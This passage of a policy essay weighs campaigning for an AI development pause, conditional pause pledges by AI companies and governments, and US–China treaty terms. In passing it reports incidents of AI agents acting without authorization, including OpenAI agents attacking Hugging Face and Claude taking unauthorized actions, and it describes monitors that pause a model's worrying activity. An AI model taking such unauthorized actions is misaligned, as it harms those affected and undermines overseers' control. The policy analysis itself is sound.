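| 5% to 6% | Stays at 50% | Falls by 0.1 points |
| 5% to 6% | 50% to 45% | None |
| 5% to 6% | 50% to 53% | Falls by 0.16 points |
| 5% to 5.2% | 50% to 45% | Rises by 0.08 points |
| 5% to 8% | 50% to 45% | Falls by 0.2 points |

Adding the two benefits together slightly overstates the total, because audits would do less good during a pause. The table also leaves out the campaigners' time. If the same people could have cut the risk by 0.05 points through technical research, the campaign is a better use of their time only if it cuts the risk by more than that.

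Nobody has good evidence for most of these quantities. The benefits depend on how dangerous AI is and how much researchers would learn during a pause, which experts dispute. Estimates of the starting odds are only guesses. Plan A puts them at 5 to 20 per cent, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. A campaign's effect on the odds is even harder to estimate, because a rise from 5 to 6 per cent would be much smaller than the uncertainty about the starting odds.

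### How radical demands affect moderate ones

Researchers have some evidence about the effect on weaker measures, mostly from other movements. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants gave more support to a movement's moderate faction when another faction used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical aims did not have this effect. Most people who want a pause write letters and hold marches, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether their call for a pause would make audits look reasonable.

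A British study has the same limitation. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But Just Stop Oil was blocking a road as well as making ambitious demands, so the effect of the demands alone is unclear.

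In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether making a large request first leads people to accept a smaller one. They asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders, and everyone refused. When they then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the smaller request. The effect appeared only when the same person made both requests, so that the second looked like a concession. A campaigner who asks for a pause and then settles for audits might benefit in the same way, but one who has sworn never to settle would not. The effect may also differ for legislators, who are more used to bargaining than students are.

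Polls give some idea of how extreme a pause sounds to voters. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent the ban. Given a choice between a ban and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent no regulation. A campaigner who demands a ban is therefore unlikely to disgrace herself with voters, but she will probably lose to anybody who offers them something milder. (The choices also came without a price. Voters might like a ban less if they heard what it would do to their pensions.)

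Events may change minds more than any campaign does. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a consultancy's focus groups. In the first round, participants heard warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei and treated them as conjecture. In the second, the consultants instead gave a plain account of the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Focus groups are small, and these were about regulation, not a pause. Still, the result suggests that campaigners may do better by describing what has already happened than by quoting chief executives.

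### Pessimism that comes true

The effect of recommending a pause also depends on why people think it is infeasible. In December, before the first big open letter, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had barely considered slowing it down. She described a double standard in which some of her colleagues had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which they admitted was ambitious, but dismissed as delusional the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one.

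Grace thought part of the trouble was that people overestimate what coordination requires. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone who knows what sand is like wants to eat it. If AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, spreading good information could do much to deter people from building it. She also objected to careless use of the word "we". An American might say that "we" can't slow down because of China, but if that is the only obstacle, China is in an excellent position to propose slowing down together. She also noticed that people tend to treat any force as either zero or infinite, so if they can't delay AI for ever, they conclude that delaying it is pointless.

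Grace thought the first guess should be that slowing down was "probably" a good idea, though she did not claim to know. She also thought people should think before rejecting it. In a 2026 post, she argued for a pause as soon as possible and said that the sense that a pause is impossible is a major obstacle to people supporting one.

Suppose, for example, that ten senators would each back a pause in public if they expected at least four colleagues to join them. If each expects to be alone, all ten keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof that no one else would join. A credible survey of the ten could quickly end the deadlock. But if only three of them privately wanted a pause, the same survey would show that those who expected too little support were right.

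Americans have made this mistake about climate policy. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported various major climate policies, while the average American estimated support at around 40 per cent. A researcher could find out whether politicians are similarly wrong about each other's views on AI, which would be more useful than another poll of the public.

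Speaking up for a pause can only remove obstacles that consist of beliefs. It can't help an inspector find a better algorithm on a whiteboard, and it can't do much about a government that has considered the danger and decided to take the risk. Optimism can also mislead people as badly as pessimism. A campaigner who thinks a pause has a 5 per cent chance but tells her supporters that it is coming is deceiving them, even if she does it for their own good.

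### Plans for a crisis

Campaigners also need something to ask for when governments start paying attention. Scott Alexander, introducing Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape the future. Alexander also describes Plan A as a "floor". If a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask whether the result would be as good as Plan A's, and demand better if it wouldn't.

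Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) uses Covid to make the same point. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in government payments. Mowshowitz thinks that more planning in those first two months would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called the planners crazy.

A plan might be useful even if governments adopt only some of it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because verification and openness about research would help a good deal even without the rest of the plan. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he too would rather see governments attempt it than ignore it, because he thinks the attempt might produce the evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down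 completely.

Having a plan ready does not mean anyone will choose it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and would have to see them as one before a plan like this made sense to them. The reader also expected the politician with the simplest answer to win in a crisis, and thought a government takeover of the AI companies would sound much simpler than a treaty. Another sceptic, in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, wondered who the document was for, since people who do ordinary politics all day would find much of it too strange. Someone replied that politicians' staff read such things, and that Senator Sanders would probably not have interviewed Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario.

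This is a good argument for writing plans and showing them to officials, which takes few resources and is unlikely to annoy anyone. It is a weaker argument for a mass campaign, because somebody who thought a public call for a pause was premature could follow Friedman's advice just as easily.

### Candour and tactics

Some people who want a pause keep quiet about it so that officials will take their smaller proposals seriously. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this practice in 2023. They had met too many people who thought AI progress should stop, considered that infeasible, and so argued in public for something else while taking care to say nothing strictly false. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

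Leahy and Alfour also thought it was bad strategy. When they told politicians and investors that AI development should stop, they heard that most experts disagreed. Yet many of those experts had told them in private that a saner world would stop. To people who worry about straying outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public treats as respectable, they replied that these people's own silence kept the window where it was.

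Readers objected that "lying" was the wrong word. Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That is dishonest only if she hides her preference for $20. Another reader pointed out that many experts may not believe that AI development should stop. If everyone has to declare that belief or be accused of cowardice, people who honestly disagree will look like liars.

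A third reader offered an example of what Leahy and Alfour had in mind. Sam Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator brought this up at a hearing in May 2023 and mentioned jobs, Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was causing "significant harm to the world", a phrase broad enough to include extinction without mentioning it.

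The senators had asked Altman for his expert opinion, so he owed them a plain answer. Likewise, if a legislator asks a researcher whether audits would be enough and she thinks only a pause would be, she should say so, because the legislator is relying on her to know. A campaigner who leads a march for audits hasn't told anyone that audits are the best policy, so she misleads nobody unless she denies wanting more. Negotiators also expect each other to keep quiet about how much they would really accept. Leahy and Alfour are therefore right about advice but too harsh on campaigning. Their complaint is strongest against people who campaign for a small measure while the public takes them for neutral experts.

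The first person to speak candidly also loses more than the tenth. Leahy and Alfour admit that anyone who speaks openly will lose influence in the short run. If ten prominent researchers spoke together, each would probably lose very little. They are in something like a stag hunt, and a joint statement is a sensible way out.

### Reasons to ask for less

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, managed to be candid without campaigning. In Karnofsky's *We’re Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built it soon. He said that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause covering more capable AI, better algorithms and new chips, possibly for decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. (He has since joined the company himself.)

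Because not everyone shared his views, he worried that asking for this pause would produce a worse one. If governments banned large training runs and nothing terrible happened, people might decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf" and lift the ban, setting off the kind of faster race that critics of Plan A fear. He still thought an American moratorium would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even before other countries joined. An executive order that the next president would cancel seemed to him worse than nothing.

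Karnofsky preferred to seek agreement that AI companies should pause under certain conditions, such as a model showing a dangerous ability before anyone had adequate safeguards. People who thought the danger was remote could accept this because they expected the conditions never to arise. He hoped this larger coalition would get better laws. He still thought someone should campaign for a full pause, partly to find out how many people would support it. He published his views so that nobody would mistake silence for opposition.

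Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested something similar in response to Plan A. People who disagree about AI could settle now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and agree to take a pause seriously if enough of them happened. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many supposed red lines AI developers have already crossed with little protest. Karnofsky's approach also faces this serious problem, because a coalition that includes people who expect never to have to pause may break up when a pause is due.

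One reader told Karnofsky that he was too attached to formal policy. The reader argued that if enough people came to see building superintelligence as shameful, researchers would leave the field and investors would withdraw, with no treaty and fewer loopholes. Another reader compared this to nuclear power, which a determined minority of voters has made slow and expensive to build in many countries. But shame works best locally, so it might well drive researchers out of laboratories in California without affecting anyone in Beijing.

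Campaigning also uses time that people could spend on something else. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a law requiring AI companies to use a fixed share of their compute for safety research, published in full, and for access for outside safety groups. Kokotajlo suggested that companies use 60 per cent of their compute to serve customers, 15 per cent for their own published safety research and 10 per cent for outside researchers. That would leave 15 per cent for everything else, including the development of stronger models, which he thought was then taking about half of their compute. AI might advance at roughly half its current speed, and American companies would stay ahead of Chinese ones.

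One reader asked what was wrong with just stopping AI development. Others replied that stopping was obviously much harder to achieve, but when the questioner asked whether anyone had made a proper case that it was infeasible, nobody could name one. A reader who thought a pause unlikely admitted that people mostly assume it is very hard and leave its supporters to prove otherwise. Another said that technical safety research had received hundreds of millions of dollars and advocacy at most a few million, largely because of hunches about what was politically possible.

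A reply to *AI pause will likely backfire* made the same complaint in the 2023 debate, saying that the essay assumed, without arguing for it, that international control of AI was impossible. Some people have since made that argument, for example in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. But that essay is about whether governments would cheat, and says little about whether campaigners could change what governments want.

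How much evidence someone needs that a pause is infeasible depends on what she does with that assumption. A researcher who stays out of politics because a pause seems hopeless needs only a reasonable hunch, since she would do little damage if she were wrong. A company that builds frontier AI because it thinks nobody can stop the race uses the same hunch to justify putting everyone at risk, so Hubinger's questioner was right to expect such a company to publish a careful argument.

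Campaigning for a pause could also polarise AI policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, say that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. Such agreement is rare in American politics and would be easy to lose. If one party took up the pause as its cause, the other might come to oppose audits as well. There is no sign of this so far, but campaigners have good reason to seek supporters in both parties before seeking more in one.

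People have been wrong before about whom a call for restraint would offend. Grace reported in 2022 that many of her colleagues saw such a call as a betrayal of AI researchers, whose goodwill they needed. She answered that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either. Less than four years later, employees of the leading companies were asking for the means to slow AI down. AI had become much more alarming by then, so their letter doesn't prove that earlier campaigning was harmless, but the campaigning clearly didn't stop them from raising the subject.

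On balance, experts who think a pause would be best should say so when asked, say how likely they think it is to be adopted, and name the smaller measures they would also support. Doing so has little downside and keeps the public informed. The case for spending most of a movement's money on demanding a pause is weaker because it depends on numbers nobody has.

### What a treaty has to offer

Philosophers and lawyers had a very similar argument about climate change. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach wrote that a climate treaty must leave every state better off in its own judgment, because no state will sign one that doesn't. They wanted an ambitious treaty, but they thought it would fail if campaigners also demanded compensation for past emissions or a large transfer of wealth to poor countries.

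A rich country that pollutes heavily and has little to fear from warming might gain nothing by cutting its emissions, so under their rule poorer countries might have to pay it to do so. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who argued with Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), compared this to extortion. Critics also say that the rule takes for granted whatever a government currently wants. Voters can make a government care about things it used to ignore, and it would then sign a treaty that it would once have refused.

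Small island states demanded a climate target that many experts thought hopeless. Larger countries had settled on limiting warming to 2°C, but some islands might not survive that, so they asked for 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 did commit countries to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and many governments later used that figure to set their targets for cutting emissions. The sceptics were right about the temperature, since 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. But the demand probably did some good, because every tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces the harm. A weak commitment to an AI pause might not bring even a partial benefit, because a treaty in which governments promised to pursue efforts towards a pause could leave every company's training plans unchanged.

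Posner and Weisbach's rule is a good one for negotiators, and in one way an AI treaty should meet it more easily than a climate treaty. Much of the harm from a country's emissions falls on foreigners and on people not yet born, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the government that allowed it. How much a government gains from a pause depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. The earlier worked example scored a world led by the rival at half the value of one led by your own country. On those scores, a joint pause that leaves a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth 0.675 to each side. Two equal rivals both do better by pausing than by racing if they think the race carries a risk above 10 per cent. A country with an 88 per cent chance of winning the race does better by pausing only if it puts the risk above about 28 per cent.

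The country in the lead could ask for terms that preserve its lead. Mowshowitz reports a critic's view that China might accept equality with America in AI but would never sign a treaty that made it permanently inferior. He concludes that if America also insisted on staying ahead, there might be no terms that both could accept. A negotiator can't do much about that, but a campaigner might, if the evidence supports her, by persuading officials in Washington that the race is more dangerous than they thought. If they came to think it carried a 30 per cent risk of extinction instead of 15, they would see equality as a gain where before they would have seen it as a loss.

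## Commitments to pause if others do

Even if the American government came to see equality with China as a gain, it would not want to stop first and hope that Beijing followed. It could instead promise to stop if China did, with inspectors checking both countries. The heads of several AI companies say they favour something like this, and it appeals to people who support a pause but think pausing alone would be foolish. The promise could also serve as an excuse to continue AI development, so much depends on what those who make it do while they wait.

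### How the promise works

A party that makes a conditional commitment gives up nothing until the others act. Suppose Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models once OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese companies verifiably stopped too. If they refused, Anthropic would keep its customers and its competitive position. This removes most of the case against pausing alone, which is that a rival would use the time to catch up, though a rival might still only pretend to stop.

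Better checks reduce that danger, so each side needs less trust in the other. In the earlier example of two rival countries, each was better off holding back if it was at least 46 per cent confident that the other would too. This assumed that a country would discover cheating too late to respond. If it had a 50 per cent chance of discovering cheating in time to start racing again, it would need to be only 30 per cent confident. With a 90 per cent chance, it would need to be only 8 per cent confident.

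A promise to pause if others do can be simple. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries didn't either. The test ban treaty followed within two months.

Two such promises can also fail to produce a pause, because if each side promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. A shared starting date solves this. So does a rule that the agreement takes effect once enough parties have signed, but then it matters which parties are required. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

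The Internet Governance Project objects that an AI moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to obey it. A condition that broad would almost never be met. If each party had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 64 per cent for two parties, 33 per cent for five, and about 1 per cent for twenty. A serious promise to pause should therefore depend only on the few parties whose refusal would defeat its purpose. For a pause of a few years, those are probably the two governments and a handful of companies.

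### What makes it believable

A party can avoid keeping a conditional promise if the condition is vague. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable cuts. Governments could argue indefinitely about which cuts were comparable, and the EU never moved to the higher target.

AI companies have set themselves triggers with the same weakness. OpenAI has promised to stop work if it reaches "critical", the top level of danger in its safety policy, and to resume only with stronger safeguards. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July attack on Hugging Face may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Outsiders can't rely much on a pledge when the company that made it also decides whether its condition has been met. Amodei was vaguer in his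 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that governments might need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

A commitment to pause is easier to trust when its trigger is narrow. According to Fortune (2026), after the summer's incidents OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. These pauses don't depend on what rivals do, but their trigger is narrow enough that anyone with access can check whether the 30 minutes have passed.

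The other parties also need a way to check that a company is keeping its commitment. Amodei considers embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has started working with some. They could probably tell other American companies whether a training run had stopped, but they couldn't verify a pause at a Chinese company, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust their reports about an American one.

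A commitment to pause also needs serious consequences for backing out, and Anthropic's history suggests that the consequences are mild. The company once promised to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that it weakened that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". Anthropic lost some trust, but no court or regulator stopped the change.

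By June, Anthropic was offering to pause if its competitors did. Previously, its condition for pausing had been the state of its own safeguards. There is a respectable reason for the change, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it also means that Anthropic can no longer trigger the pause by itself.

A law would be harder to abandon. For instance, Congress could require American companies to pause once the president certifies that Chinese companies have paused, and let them restart only if inspectors find a breach or Congress votes to allow it.

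### What Amodei said on 6 December

On Sunday 6 December, Amodei posted on X that the American industry should not pause unilaterally. But he wrote that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", particularly the chances of sustaining it for long, but wrote that "we should try".

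Amodei called a looser global slowdown more realistic, according to AsiaOne. Advanced democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds national regulation and limits on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This slowdown would not require a treaty, so it would be easier to start than a pause, but also easier to abandon.

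Amodei had previously been more dismissive of a pause. In an earlier interview, he said he was not at all an advocate of pausing because it was "just not possible". He argued that America's adversaries would build the technology anyway, and that anyone who proposed even slight restraint would face opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. As recently as 30 November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

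A pause that included China would remove the first reason. The other two count against any pause, so Amodei either gave them less weight six days later or, more probably, had been thinking in November mainly of a pause by democracies alone. The December statement doesn't address the obstacle of capital, and investors would presumably resist a global pause about as hard as a national one.

The statement makes more sense given his estimate, reported by AsiaOne, that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. Finke puts America's lead over China at around seven months, so the United States couldn't pause for that long alone without falling behind. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined the United States having a two-year lead and perhaps using six months of it to make AI safe. The same share of a seven-month lead is less than two months.

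Asked about Amodei's comments two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism", a global framework based on broad consensus, and prompt measures to stop AI getting out of control. She neither accepted a pause nor ruled one out. Amodei hadn't really made an offer she could accept, because he runs one company and cannot commit the United States to a pause.

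### Where the others stand

Anthropic first set out its conditional offer in June, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They warned that AI capable of designing its own successor, though not inevitable, might arrive before most institutions were ready. The option to slow down or pause would give society and alignment research time to keep up.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July promised less than Anthropic had. They included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't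 want a pause" but do want the option of one. The signatories asked for the means to check a conditional commitment without making one, which is probably why so many people from rival companies could sign.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already gone further in one respect. Asked by an interviewer at Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. A few months earlier, the activist Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office to demand a similar promise. Hassabis's answer doesn't bind DeepMind, but it would make a later refusal harder to explain.

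PauseAI also wants a joint pause but, unlike Amodei, would have individual countries stop without waiting for one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes a position between them. He works at the AI Futures Project and thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for China to agree, and then try very hard to negotiate. The pause would gain time and show China that America is serious. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, he thinks America should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing.

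The Soviet Union tried something similar in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after about a year and a half. The moratorium still strengthened the case that outsiders could verify a ban, because during it the Soviets let American scientists install earthquake detectors near their main test site. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and lost little by waiting. A year and a half without AI research would be more than twice as long as America's lead, so Lifland's plan needs a much shorter deadline for the talks.

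### What one country can do first

A government can do much of what Carlsmith calls building the brakes without anyone else's consent. It can register powerful chips, give an official the legal power to stop a training run, fund research on verification, and rehearse a halt with the companies. If no deal is reached, it will have spent money on this preparation but lost hardly any of its lead.

Domestic rules that slow AI require a greater sacrifice than a commitment to pause if others do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four such rules and argues that the US government could already impose a basic version with almost no preparation.

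| Rule | Suggested level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Some safety research also makes AI more capable |
| Older models only | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise what counts as AI research |
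| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors could be wrong, or give in to pressure |

The project would start with the simplest rule and work towards the last, adopting either the second or the third in between. The limit of 1 per cent a month is a rough guess at what America could achieve while staying ahead of China. The project admits that this risk is very high. Three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30 per cent over a year.

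These rules would slow China a little too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and steal from. The United States could also make the rules part of an offer to China. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States tighten its limit on risk if China adopts similar regulation and relax it if China speeds up. This resembles Kokotajlo's idea of regulating at home and then inviting China to match. By then American inspectors would have some experience, and Beijing could see exactly what it was being asked to adopt.

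The psychologist Charles Osgood recommended a similar method for the Cold War in 1962. One side announces a small concession, invites the other to match it, and makes further concessions only if the other side does. If a government with a seven-month lead over China gave up one month and then waited for China to respond, it would risk only that month of its lead.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also doubts that China would accept permanent second place, so he wants the United States to seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development if China refuses. This could work only if the United States really would drop the threat once China joined. By contrast, Amodei's proposal gives China little to gain by agreeing, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line" on chips.

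### An offer or an excuse

Critics find these conditional commitments suspiciously convenient. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic made its June offer three days after filing to go public, and Karpf observes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. A company that expects its condition to fail can promise almost anything and keep training models without breaking its word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to set a good example, saying that the company induces others to race by racing itself.

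The best defence of these commitments is that a public promise changes what rivals expect. If OpenAI believes that Anthropic would stop alongside it, OpenAI has less reason to assume that the race is unavoidable. Outsiders can also cite the promise later. If verification becomes good enough, a company that has spent years saying it would then pause will find it awkward to add new conditions.

A conditional promise is supposed to cost little when the others refuse, so its low cost doesn't show who is right. What the promiser does to make the condition more or less likely is better evidence. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, the promise earns it 5 in goodwill, and the condition has a 2 per cent chance of being met. The promise costs the company 2 on average, so it would gain by making it even if it opposed a pause. Now suppose that lobbying for a treaty would raise the chance to 10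 per cent. The average cost would rise to 10, more than the goodwill is worth, so only a company that wanted a joint pause would lobby for one.

Anthropic does quite well on this test within the United States. It invited evaluators in without waiting for its rivals to do so, and any joint pause among American companies would need such evaluators. It has also shown that it can slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the summer. No incident forced Anthropic to delay its next model's main training until January. When it did so, it also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

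The six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, though perhaps a small one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so investors can't have been very worried. A company might also accept a six-week delay to get a better and more secure product. The delay would be better evidence about a joint pause if Anthropic had offered to prolong it for as long as its competitors did the same. Instead, Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its own progress on safety and security falls short by January (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*), which at least restores a condition for delay that the company can act on alone.

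Anthropic's 14-day wait before letting a new model help build its successor is harder to judge. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. A sincere supporter of joint restraint might accept a short wait now and the full wait once it applies to everyone, but someone who wanted credit for restraint while giving up little might also choose a short wait. A promise to move to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google did would help distinguish the two motives, and evaluators already inside the company could check whether Anthropic kept it.

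So far Anthropic looks fairly serious about slowing down with other American companies, but much less serious about including China. Lifland complains that the November essay rarely mentions international coordination, and almost all its detail is about American law. If Amodei means "we should try", he could publish the terms of a pause that Anthropic would accept, press Washington to propose it, and say which export controls he would give up in return.

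The American government has done even less. It agreed to a hotline and a dialogue, but it has not told China what it would do if China paused, or what inspections it would need before pausing too. Stating these terms would give China a specific proposal to accept or refuse.
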